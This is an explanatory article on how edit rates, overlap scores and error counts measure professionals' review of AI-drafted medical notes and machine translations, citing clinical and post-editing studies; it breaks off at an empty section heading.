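# Edit rates and retained errors when professionals review AI-drafted documents

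## How a machine draft becomes a signed document

A machine draft is text that speech recognition, machine translation or a language model produces for a person to review and sign. Doctors, radiologists, lawyers, police officers and translators all work with such drafts now. The program works from raw material, such as a recorded conversation, a scan, a foreign text or a case file, and produces something that looks like a finished document. A professional reads it, makes any necessary changes, and signs or delivers the result. A careful review removes the machine's errors before anyone relies on the document. If the review is careless, the errors remain in the signed document, and readers can't tell this from the document itself.

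The edit rate, which is the share of words that professionals change in a draft, is easy to measure for anyone who has both versions, because a computer can compare the draft with the final text. The errors they miss are harder to measure, because somebody has to establish what the document should have contained. Hospitals, vendors and researchers are therefore tempted to use the edit rate as a measure of how well the draft was checked. The central problem of the subject is whether the edit rate can measure that.

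### How common these drafts are

The best usage counts come from medicine and mostly concern the ambient AI scribe, software that records a medical visit and drafts the note. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and early February, 28% of US physicians said they used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes. Thirty percent used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% to draft replies to patients' messages. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, found in January 2026 that 29% used scribes or other voice-based documentation tools, up from 20% the previous April. In May, the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, also put the share at about 30%. The figure for late 2026 is probably higher,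 because use had been rising steeply.

Access to ambient AI scribes is much more common than regular use. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals using Epic, the leading American health-record system, had adopted an ambient tool, a figure that TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* dates to June 2025. But in a study of more than 1,800 scribe users at five US institutions, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, only 32% used the tool in more than half of their visits. By contrast, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) found near-universal uptake among eligible physicians at one large academic health network.

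British doctors started using AI scribes later. In August 2025, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* were using one, and another 39% planned to start soon. England's National Health Service has since approved 19 suppliers, according to Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?*

### One visit note, from recording to signature

Every machine draft passes through the same five steps: source, draft, review, edits, and sign-off. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a typical visit note. Jeannine Urban went for a 30-minute check-up at a practice in Media, Pennsylvania, where an AI scribe took notes while she and the doctor, Dina Capalongo, talked about rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes.

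**The source** of the draft is sound alone, which has changed how Capalongo examines patients. Listening to the artery under a patient's jaw, Capalongo may now say aloud that there is no "bruit" (a murmur that can indicate narrowed arteries), because the software can't record a finding that nobody speaks. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) lists other things lost this way: gestures, observations the doctor doesn't mention, and unspoken reasoning. Some doctors compensate by narrating. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one clinician says that when a patient points at a rash, the trick is to say out loud which arm it is on. Others stay quiet on purpose. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a professor of colon and rectal surgery, told KFF Health News that reciting findings over a frightened patient during an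 uncomfortable examination is insensitive, and that it is better to record them afterwards.

A chain of programs produces the machine draft. As Kuhn describes it, speech recognition first converts the digitized sound into a transcript, and further processing marks who said what. A language model then writes the note from the transcript, following instructions about format. Each program works only on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can carry through to the note and read quite naturally there. If the software attributes a sentence to the wrong speaker, the doctor's question becomes the patient's complaint. Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians who used one commercial scribe at the University of California, Irvine, and these clinicians had seen more serious errors. One draft assigned a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another included a discussion of somebody else's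 chemotherapy order, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. Even when the transcript is perfect, the language model can record a symptom the patient denied as one the patient has, or turn a "possibly" into a diagnosis.

Capalongo's drafts arrive within minutes, usually before the doctor has left the room, according to Gulf Today's *At some doctors offices AI is listening in exam room* (2025).

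**Human review** comes next, and it depends mainly on what the reviewer can compare the draft with. Capalongo was at the visit and can check the draft from memory, which is presumably better at ten past nine than at six in the evening, after a dozen other patients. Capalongo can also check it against the transcript or recording, if the software offers it. Lee Schwamm of Yale, in ConsultantLive's *AI scribes help reduce burnout with Lee Schwamm MD*, points to tools that let a doctor trace each phrase of the note back to the transcript or audio.

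Retention periods for the audio and transcript vary widely. UCLA Health keeps both for 14 days, and Microsoft's scribe stores them for up to 90, the Oman Observer reports. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a period of six years. SimplePractice, whose customers include psychotherapists, deletes the audio as soon as the transcript exists, so a therapist who suspects that the software misheard a word can check it only against memory. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, note that vendors follow no common standard, and that immediate deletion protects privacy but makes it impossible to verify the transcript. They suggest keeping the audio at least until the clinician has validated the text.

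Reviewers in other professions have different material to check a draft against. A radiologist can reopen the image. A translator is better off still, because the complete foreign text is beside the draft and little outside it matters. A police officer has memory and perhaps camera footage. A lawyer has the case file but must look up each cited decision elsewhere, and a search that finds nothing may be the only sign that a decision is invented. The worst-placed reviewer is someone who signs for a conversation they did not attend and whose recording is gone, because they can judge only whether the draft is plausible.

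**The edits** are the changes the reviewer then makes, and many of them have nothing to do with factual errors. Capalongo and a colleague told Gulf Today that their drafts rarely contain errors; a doctor might fix the spelling of a colleague's name or delete an irrelevant detail. Of the 30 clinicians in Guo and colleagues' interviews, 17 talked about editing to keep the record accurate, while 26 talked about making the note more professional or quicker to read. The interviewers had shown them examples of both kinds of edit, so these numbers reflect what clinicians recognize in their own work, not how often each kind occurs. A substantive edit changes the facts or the judgment that a document conveys. Replacing "black stool" with the medical term "melena" changes only the style, but adding that the patient denies it is a substantive edit.

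An ungrounded edit is a substantive edit that adds information the drafting system never had. For example, when Melton-Meaux adds a finding that nobody spoke aloud, the edit improves the note but doesn't show that the software made a mistake, because even perfect speech recognition could not have picked up the finding.

At **sign-off**, the professional takes responsibility for the final document. The law professor Sharona Hoffman explains in the Oman Observer that the clinician has to review the scribe's note before it enters the record and answer for its accuracy. On liability, Kuhn likewise says that clinicians remain responsible for what they sign, whoever or whatever wrote it.

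The signature matters just as much to readers, who take it to mean that somebody checked the note. The next doctor adjusts a dose and an insurer pays a claim based on the note, though neither was in the room or is likely to hear the recording. Patients can read their notes but typically cannot access the audio or the transcript. If those files still exist when someone complains or sues, a lawyer may ask for them, though *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* describes their standing relative to the official record as an open question.

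John Lee, in *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk to a National Academies workshop in April 2026, used the phrase "laundered history" for the way an error in a signed note can come to look like established fact. The error spreads to the patient's problem list and to disease registries, and later an AI summary of the chart presents it as confirmed medical history. By then the error appears to have several sources, but they are all copies of the same one.

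### Errors, and what becomes of them

Another speaker at that workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany, described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop the drug, but the scribe's draft read "Continue tacrolimus."

An error of commission is something wrong in the draft. These errors include hallucinations, which are statements that nothing in the source supports. KFF Health News gives the example of a note that records a planned referral to a neurologist when the doctor never mentioned one. An error of omission is a missing fact that should be in the document, such as a side effect the patient reported or a symptom the patient denied having.

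A doctor who remembers the visit will probably stop at a wrong line such as "Continue tacrolimus" when reading the note. To notice a missing side effect, the doctor has to reconstruct the visit without a prompt from the page and compare it with the note, which is slower and harder than reading. Kuhn warns that omissions may therefore be harder to detect than obviously wrong insertions, and cites a simulation in which omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors in scribes' notes. If that proportion holds in real clinics, ordinary proofreading is worst at catching the most common kind of error.

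Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can also affect the reviewer. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Psychologists had studied the problem in aviation long before the Act. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking and processing".

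(That older literature also speaks of omission and commission errors, and means something else by them. There the words describe what the person does: missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or following the machine's bad advice. In research on notes, and from here on, they describe what is wrong with the document.)

In a 2017 experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students in their last two years prescribed drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated system that gave correct warnings, incorrect warnings or none. In the simplest scenarios, students missed 38.3% fewer prescribing errors with correct warnings than with no warnings, and 33.3% more with incorrect ones. Incorrect warnings were presumably worse than none because the students had left part of the checking to the system.

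The result may not carry over directly to drafts, since a warning on a screen is much smaller than a finished note. Drafts may be harder to resist. *Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in the Lancet, predicted that doctors would struggle to push back against notes that already seem complete, and Kuhn thinks fluent prose discourages scrutiny. Repetition also makes careful review harder. "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time," Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News. Still, quickly signing an unchanged draft is not in itself automation bias, because the doctor may have read it properly and found nothing to correct.

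Review can end in four ways, which the tacrolimus note illustrates. When the draft wrongly says "continue", the doctor may correct the error by changing it to "stop". The doctor may also sign without noticing, which leaves a retained error, or notice that something is off but change the line to "reduce tacrolimus", which replaces one error with another. In the fourth case, the draft correctly says "stop", but the doctor deletes the wrong line while tidying the medication list, which creates an introduced error.

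Someone who has only the draft and the signed note can count the words that changed. The correction, the botched correction and the introduced error all count as edits of about the same size, although only the correction made the note accurate. The retained error adds nothing to the count, so it looks the same as a correct sentence that the doctor read carefully and left alone.

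## How the amount of editing is calculated

An edit rate depends on what counts as one edit and what the number of edits is divided by. Researchers and vendors have made both choices in several ways, so two people comparing the same draft with the same signed note can report very different rates.

### Counting the edits

In an invented example, the draft reads "Since Monday the patient has had a headache and nausea", which is 10 words. The doctor changes it to "The patient has had a severe headache and vomiting since Monday", which is 11. An observer would count three changes: the doctor moved "since Monday" to the end, added "severe", and replaced "nausea" with "vomiting".

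Most counts start from edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. A program can calculate it in words or in characters. The method has no operation for moving text, so moving "since Monday" from the beginning to the end counts as four edits, two deletions and two insertions. One insertion for "severe" and one substitution for "vomiting" bring the distance to six words, ignoring capital letters.

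A Myers diff gives seven. Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, described a fast way to find the shortest list of insertions and deletions between two texts, and programmers soon built it into the Unix file-comparison tool diff. The length of that list is

D = N + M − 2L

where N and M are the numbers of words in the two texts, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, gaps allowed. In the example that sequence is "the patient has had a headache and", so D = 10 + 11 − 14 = 7. The extra edit comes from "vomiting". Without substitutions, replacing a word takes one deletion and one insertion.

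Whether a replacement counts as one edit or two can change the total by almost half. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, ran a word-level Myers diff on 314 drafted sections from 200 visit notes at the University of California, Irvine. They reported 1,804 edits: 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. Counting each replacement as a deletion plus an insertion would have given 2,659.

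Translation researchers wanted a count closer to what the person at the keyboard would say. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, added a fourth operation, the shift, which moves a run of consecutive words to another place. A shift costs one edit, however many words it moves and however far. With that rule, the headache passage takes three edits. Their human-targeted measure, HTER, is

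HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected version

Snover and colleagues divided the number of edits by the average length of independent reference translations, because annotators could otherwise lower the score by writing long corrections. When only a draft and its corrected version exist, the divisor has to be the corrected version's word count.

In the original procedure, Snover and colleagues coached four native English speakers to repair the output of two Arabic-to-English systems with as few edits as possible, and warned that people who simply edited would produce much higher scores. Translators and doctors get no such coaching at work, so an HTER from real documents mixes necessary repairs with preferences. Even the coached annotators missed some errors. When other annotators checked the repaired sentences without seeing the machine's version,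 they changed another 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small slips such as verb agreement. HTER also counts only the final wording, even if a person rewrote a phrase several times, as *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (2017) points out.

For ambient AI scribes, the figure often comes from the vendor. In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, described by Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the vendor calculated

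percentage retained = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ words in the final note)

with additions, substitutions and deletions all counting as edits. Taylor and colleagues subtracted this from 100% to get a percentage changed, which they describe as the share of AI-generated words that physicians changed. That isn't quite what the formula measures, because it divides by the words in the final note, including any the doctor wrote.

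### Overlap and similarity

Other measures count what the two texts have in common. ROUGE, which comes from research on automatic summaries, counts shared words or runs of words. The balanced score for ROUGE-1, the simplest form, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The headache sentences share nine words, so the score is 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighboring words and gives 0.63.

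BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is calculated from the shares of the draft's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in the other text. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, lowered if the draft is shorter than the other text. Moving text lowers the score sharply because longer runs break easily. Snover and colleagues give the example of a fluent news sentence that scored 32.3%, although its only real fault was a missing "American".

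| Measure | Calculation for the headache passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level edit distance | 6 ÷ 11 final words | 55% changed |
| Percentage retained | 1 − 6 ÷ 11 | 45% retained |
| Myers diff | 7 ÷ 11 final words | 64% changed |
| HTER | 3 ÷ 11 final words | 27% changed |
| ROUGE-1 | 2 × 9 ÷ (10 + 11) | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2 × 6 ÷ (9 + 10) | 0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.50 for the shared runs × 0.90 for length | 0.46 |

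Embedding similarity attempts to measure how close two documents are in meaning. A language model turns each document into a long list of numbers, and documents about similar things get similar lists. The usual way to compare the lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The amount of semantic change is one minus the cosine similarity.

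In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of measure on the same edits. They gave resident physicians at NYU Langone Health three minutes to improve each of two summaries of a hospital stay, one by a language model and one by the patient's own physicians, without revealing which was which. Across 100 stays, the residents changed the model's summaries by 31.5% in character-level edit distance but only 2.4% in meaning. They changed the physicians' summaries by 44.8% and 4.9%, respectively.

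An embedding mostly captures what a document is about, so a high similarity score doesn't show that the residents' edits were nearly all cosmetic. Small and colleagues explain that a note about pneumonia scores closer to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. Two versions of a note about the same hospital stay will score close together almost whatever the editor changes, and a note that continues a drug probably scores very close to one that stops it.

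### What to divide by

Small and colleagues divided the edits by the length of the longer document, before or after editing, which keeps the result between 0 and 100%. The Davis vendor divided by the length of the final note. Dividing by the length of the draft is a more natural way to measure how much of the machine's text survived. The choice greatly affects the result when the doctor makes the note longer or shorter, but matters little when the doctor swaps words one for one. The following table starts from a 300-word draft and counts edits by word-level edit distance.

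| What the doctor does | Edits | ÷ draft words | ÷ final words | ÷ longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces one word | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Restyles 60 words, one for one | 60 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Adds 100 words of reasoning | 100 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Deletes a 100-word section | 100 | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Deletes 200 words | 200 | 67% | 200% | 67% |
| Pastes in a 300-word template | 300 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
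| Moves a 40-word paragraph from top to bottom | 80 | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Dividing by the final note makes added text look smaller than deleted text of the same length. It can also give nonsensical results, such as 200% of the note changed and minus 100% retained when a doctor cuts 200 of 300 words. The highest figure that Taylor and colleagues report is exactly 100%, which could reflect a completely rewritten note or a cap that the vendor applied. In the NYU study, the machine's summaries shrank from an average of 282 words to 237, so dividing by the final text would have raised the 31.5% figure.

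Pasted templates are a particular problem because they can raise the edit rate even when the doctor changes nothing in the draft. Many doctors paste a standard paragraph for a normal physical examination into every note. In the table, a doctor who does this and leaves the draft unchanged has an edit rate of 50% or 100%. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only the sections that the software drafted, as Guo and colleagues did. They then have to decide how to treat drafted sections that the doctor never put into the note. Counting them as deletions raises the edit rate, while leaving them out hides the cases where the doctor rejected a whole section.

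How a measure counts a moved paragraph matters because doctors often reorganize drafts. Clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues at Irvine described rearranging notes to fit the record system's list of problems, and one complained that the drafts were "too wordy and paragraphy". Under HTER, moving the paragraph would count as a single edit, for an edit rate of 0.3%.

The zero-edit share avoids the question of what to divide by, at least within each note:

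zero-edit share = drafts signed with no change ÷ all drafts signed

At Davis, 143 of the 960 notes with note-level data (14.9%) had no edits. Correcting a single comma removes a note from this group. The share of unedited notes also depends heavily on which notes a study includes. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their sample cannot be used to calculate this share.

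### One dangerous word and sixty harmless ones

The first two rows of the table matter most for oversight. If the tacrolimus note Yazdany described is 300 words long, the doctor who changes "continue" to "stop" makes one edit, for an edit rate of 1 ÷ 300, or 0.3%. A colleague who replaces 60 words of everyday phrasing in the same draft with medical terms but misses the drug error has an edit rate of 60 ÷ 300, or 20%.

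The colleague therefore appears to have reviewed the note 60 times as much, yet signed the version that could harm the patient. Changing the denominator doesn't help, because the note stays the same length, and counting characters instead of words doesn't help much. The share of notes signed without edits treats both notes alike, since both doctors changed something. All these measures give a word the same weight whether it names a drug decision or fills out a sentence.

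### Grouping edits by purpose

An alternative to counting words is to count decisions. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines an atomic edit as "the smallest unit of textual change attributable to a single underlying clinician intent". If the tacrolimus note also listed the drug among the patient's current medicines and promised a refill, a doctor might fix all three lines. Those changes would be several word edits but one atomic edit, because the doctor made them all for the same reason.

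Atomic edits still don't measure importance. The colleague's 60 restyled words might also count as a single atomic edit, if the only aim was to make the wording more medical, and both doctors would then have a count of one. Identifying the intent behind an edit also involves some guesswork. Jeong and colleagues, several of whom worked at the scribe vendor Abridge, had a language model infer the reason for each change from the text instead of asking the doctors.

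Guo and colleagues instead grouped edits by their location in the text. They defined an edit unit as the smallest run of whole sentences that contains a set of changed words, which reduced the 1,804 edits to 713 units. Eight coders then labeled the units by hand, marking changes to clinical content, terminology or style. The coders' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

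A third approach compares content sentence by sentence. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares a machine draft with an expert's reply to the same patient message, using a trained language model to check which parts of the reply the draft already covers. The score combines the share of the draft that could be kept with the share of the expert's reply that the draft covers. It predicts how much editing a draft needs, which is useful for choosing between systems, but it does not measure the edits a reviewer actually made.

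Jeong and colleagues then classify each atomic edit as clinical if it changes the medical content, or non-clinical if it changes only format, organization or style. They divide clinical edits further into corrections of factual errors, corrections of omissions, removals of correct but unnecessary detail, changes in how specific a statement is, and changes in how certain it sounds.

The two studies draw the line between content and style differently. Jeong and colleagues classify replacing "black stool" with "melena" as a clinical edit because it makes the wording more specific, while Guo and colleagues classify it as terminology. Changing "due to" to "likely due to" is also a clinical edit for Jeong and colleagues, but a style edit for Guo and colleagues. The studies' percentages of "clinical" edits are therefore not comparable, and neither figure equals the percentage of substantive edits.

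A clinical edit is grounded if the material available to the software explains the change, and ungrounded otherwise. If the doctor told the patient to stop tacrolimus and the microphone picked it up, changing "continue" to "stop" is grounded and corrects the software's mistake. If the doctor said "continue" during the visit and changed the plan that evening after seeing a blood test, the same edit is ungrounded, and the draft was an accurate record of the visit. Telling the two apart requires the transcript or recording. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes in one vendor's data contain at least one ungrounded edit.

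The third distinction is between global edits, which most clinicians would want, and personal edits, which reflect an individual's habits, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs. A personal edit can still be clinical, for instance when a doctor tends to word diagnoses more cautiously than colleagues do.

Jeong and colleagues designed the scheme to choose training data for models, where an ungrounded edit is harmful because it teaches the model to add facts it has no source for. They had a language model label edits in partly simulated hospital summaries and compared its labels with clinicians' judgments. The labels matched on 75% of edits for clinical versus non-clinical, and on 78% for grounded versus ungrounded in the summaries from one of the three drafting models. For global versus personal, they matched on 52%, which is about chance level for two labels. The 75% and 52% figures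 are based on 25 edits or fewer. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other, so an automated breakdown of edits by type is best treated as a rough estimate.

### The 2022 comparison of metrics

Despite these problems, plain edit distance beat more sophisticated measures in one test. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners worked through 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. For every consultation, each doctor listened to the audio, took notes, corrected five candidate notes, and listed every incorrect statement and omission in them. Language models of the time wrote four of the candidate notes and the consulting doctor wrote the fifth, but the evaluators didn't know that one was human. The researchers then checked how well 18 automatic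 metrics matched the correction times and error counts for the 1,425 corrected notes.

Character-level Levenshtein distance best predicted how long a note took to correct. When the researchers measured the distance from each note to its own corrected version, its rank correlation with correction time was 0.78, where 1 would mean that both put the notes in the same order. BERTScore, a popular embedding measure, reached 0.69. When the researchers compared each note with the consulting doctor's note instead, the correlation fell to 0.55 for Levenshtein distance and 0.50 for BERTScore. The number of sentences in the note had a correlation of 0.41.

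For the number of errors, the stronger metric depended on how Moramarco and colleagues combined scores across three comparison texts. When they took the maximum score, Levenshtein distance reached 0.76 and BERTScore 0.74, but when they took the average, BERTScore reached 0.71 and Levenshtein distance 0.65.

The result is good evidence that worse drafts need more editing when people correct everything they find. The doctors in this study had the audio, instructions to produce an accurate note, and about 30 paid hours each. They also had plenty to correct, because the machine-written notes averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions in about 21 sentences. By contrast, a doctor with many patients waiting and a much cleaner draft may edit mostly for style. If that doctor signs the note without reading it, the edit distance is zero no matter how many errors the draft contains.

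### Correction rate and retained errors

To find out whether a review worked, someone has to count errors:

correction rate = errors the reviewer removed ÷ errors in the draft

retained errors per document = draft errors still present at sign-off ÷ documents signed

If that line is the only error in the draft of the tacrolimus note, the doctor who changed one word has a correction rate of 100% and no retained errors, while the colleague who restyled 60 words has a correction rate of 0% and one retained error.

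Judging a clinic requires both the correction rate and the number of retained errors per note. Suppose that one clinic's 100 drafts contain 50 errors and the doctors remove 40. The correction rate is 80%, with 0.1 retained errors per note. At another clinic with better software, 100 drafts contain only 10 errors, and the doctors remove five. Their correction rate is just 50%, but their notes have 0.05 retained errors each, half as many. The second clinic's notes are safer even though its reviewers are less careful. Neither figure includes introduced errors, which need a separate count. A study should also state how it treats a botched correction such as "reduce tacrolimus".

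Both formulas need a list of the draft's errors that doesn't come from the reviewer's edits. If researchers treat every factual edit as an error found and everything else as correct, reviewers will appear to have removed 100% of the errors, because the list will leave out any they missed. Ungrounded edits would also add "errors" the software never made.

Asking the reviewers directly is better but has a similar weakness. Taylor and colleagues had physicians record the errors in drafts documenting their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards. These lists can include errors the physicians noticed but didn't bother to fix, but not errors they failed to notice. Omissions are therefore the most likely errors to be missing from the lists.

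An independent list therefore has to come from other people working from the recording, the image or the source text, and even they will disagree. In the 2022 study, the five doctors' agreement on the number of incorrect statements was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect, and for omissions it was 0.37. Both are below the usual minimum of 0.667. Some of the doctors expected a thorough note and others only the essentials, so they disagreed about what was missing. In one case, a senior clinician checked the "incorrect statements" that the evaluators had found in a human-written note and judged that they weren't errors, because the consulting doctor had reasonably inferred conditions that the patient never named.

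## What translators' editing of machine translation showed

Researchers measured how translators correct machine drafts, a task called post-editing, long before doctors had ambient AI scribes. This is the easiest kind of review to grade because the source text contains everything the translation should contain. A second translator can list the draft's errors and check which ones the first translator removed. Several translation studies therefore report both how much translators edited and how many errors they left.

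The studies below used two kinds of translation software. Statistical machine translation, the standard until about 2016, assembled sentences from fragments of earlier translations and often got the grammar wrong. Neural machine translation, which Google launched in 2016, reads much more naturally. None of the studies tested a general-purpose language model like those that now draft visit notes, and even the 2026 study used dedicated translation engines.

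### Time, keystrokes and thought

Hans Krings, who published an early book on post-editing in 2001, distinguished three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Technical effort is the physical work of inserting, deleting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the thinking, which researchers estimate from pauses and eye movements. HTER is based only on the final wording, so it is at best a partial measure of technical effort.

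Two of the nine professionals in Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (2016) had an HTER of about 50%. One made 7.6 insertions and deletions per word because they kept rewriting the same passages, and the other made 3.5. The slowest of the nine had the third-lowest HTER. This translator left the editing window more than 100 times per text, probably to look things up, and none of that work counts as an edit.

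Daems and colleagues compared the measures directly in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing* (2017). Thirteen professional translators and 10 master's students corrected Google's Dutch translations of English newspaper passages while software logged their keystrokes and a camera tracked their eyes. Two of the researchers had already marked the errors in the drafts and weighted them by severity. Worse drafts raised HTER, editing time and the number of times the eyes came to rest on the text.

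The measures rose with different errors, though. HTER rose with spelling mistakes, grammatical agreement mistakes and shifts in meaning. Time rose most with coherence problems, such as a sentence that doesn't follow from the one before. Spelling and agreement mistakes predicted only HTER. A page of wrong word endings can therefore have a high edit rate but take little thought to fix, while a passage that contradicts itself may take minutes to sort out even if only a word or two needs changing.

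### Worse drafts and worse translations

Sanchez-Torron and Koehn tested how the quality of the machine draft affects editing. They built nine statistical English–Spanish systems by repeatedly halving the training data, from 14.7 million sentences to 57,000. Each translator corrected four news articles that mixed output from all nine systems. Each one-point increase in a system's BLEU score cut editing time by about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3–4%. HTER was 41% for the best system and 50% for the worst.

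Translators did not remove every error, and their extra editing did not bring the worst drafts up to the level of the others. The researchers scored each corrected sentence for errors and set a pass mark of 95%. Among sentences from the worst system, 24% failed, compared with 11% from the best. Nearly all the serious errors that remained were errors of meaning, mostly mistranslations. The quality of the edited text did not strictly follow the ranking of the systems. The sixth-best system ended up with the cleanest text, and only its lead over the worst system was statistically significant.

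Across translators, unlike across machines, more editing tended to go with better final text. The three translators who edited most, with HTERs of 50–54%, left 13% of their sentences below the pass mark. The four who edited least, at 34–39%, left 17%. The two lightest editors were the only two with a professional certificate in post-editing, and 18–20% of their sentences failed. With nine translators, these differences could easily be chance. Still, a high edit rate can come from a bad machine or from a thorough translator, and in this experiment only the bad machine went with worse final text.

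*DivEMT* (2022) compared translators' edits to the output of two neural systems across several target languages. Translators generally changed more when the target language was less related to English or had more complicated word forms.

Neural systems also weakened the link between draft quality and final quality. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues had 15 professionals correct English–Czech output from 13 neural systems, and 17 other professionals then reviewed the results. Better systems still led to fewer changes, but BLEU no longer reliably predicted the time spent or the final quality. One likely reason is that most of these systems were good and had similar scores, whereas the scores of the 2016 systems were deliberately spread out.

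### Post-edited and from-scratch translation

A draft could do harm even if it saves time, by leading translators to accept sentences they would never have written. Several early studies therefore compared post-edited text with text that people had translated from scratch, and they disagreed. O'Curran (2014), in *Translation Quality in Post-Edited versus Human-Translated Segments*, summarizes them:

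- Plitt and Masselot, working with 12 professionals at the software company Autodesk, found more errors in the from-scratch translations.
- Guerberof found 26% more errors in the post-edited segments. (A segment is the unit that translation software displays at one time, usually a sentence.)
- Fiederer and O'Brien's evaluators rated post-edited text as clearer and more accurate, but preferred the style of the human translations.
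- Garcia's reviewers preferred the post-edited version in 33 of 56 cases, but Garcia's translators were trainees.
- Peruzzi found that quality differed more between languages than between the two ways of working.

O'Curran tested six translators of antivirus software documentation, and the reviewers didn't know which segments had started as machine drafts. Post-edited text had fewer errors per 1,000 words than text translated from scratch in all three languages: 1.4 versus 1.6 in Spanish, 4.0 versus 5.8 in French and 8.5 versus 9.0 in Brazilian Portuguese. But these rates are based on only 35 errors in total, and the Spanish result compares three errors with one. O'Curran also reports three times as many style errors in the from-scratch text after adjusting for length, but each group had only two such errors.

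Together, these studies give little reason to think that starting from a machine draft makes technical translations much worse. They can't show how well the translators checked the drafts, because a good draft can have few errors even if nobody reads it.

Error counts may also miss a subtler effect of post-editing, because a text can read like a translation even if a reviewer would mark no sentence as wrong. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited machine translations with human translations on measures of simplification, conformity to common usage and interference from the source language. Toral calls the language of post-edited text "an exacerbated translationese", meaning that it has more of the traits that distinguish translations from other writing.

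### Errors that read well

Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeated a 2014 experiment with newer software. In 2014, 43 students corrected Google's statistical English-to-Japanese translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. In the repeat, 28 students with similar English scores corrected Google's neural translation of the same passage.

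| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Amount of editing (1 − similarity to the draft) | 0.247 | 0.210 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 78% | 68% |
| Major errors left, average per student | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students who had the better draft corrected a smaller share of its errors, but their final translation was better because the draft had fewer errors to begin with. They didn't find the work noticeably easier.

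Two sentences account for half of the errors that remained. The first describes how, after Apple failed to deliver a new operating system, "Gil Amelio turned to NeXT Computer". In the neural draft, Amelio moved to NeXT, as if changing jobs. The Japanese reads naturally, and most students left the mistranslation unchanged. They edited this sentence less than average, but it contained 38% of all the errors they missed or mishandled. In the second sentence, Jobs was credited as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, which the draft mistranslated as Jobs joining as an executive producer. Students edited this sentence more than average, but some changed the verb to "invested money", which is also wrong.

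This is weak evidence that fluent drafts make people less careful. The drop in the correction rate wasn't statistically significant, and it came from one text with ten major errors. The students were English majors who had taken two or three classes on post-editing, and Yamada thinks some didn't know what the English meant. However, studies of working translators suggest the same effect. Yamada cites Comparin and Mendes, who found that post-editing in a business setting removed 85% of the errors in English–Italian translations. Fluency errors declined, but a relatively high number of accuracy errors remained. The serious errors left in the 2016 Spanish texts were also mostly mistranslations.

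### Telling an accepted sentence from a skipped one

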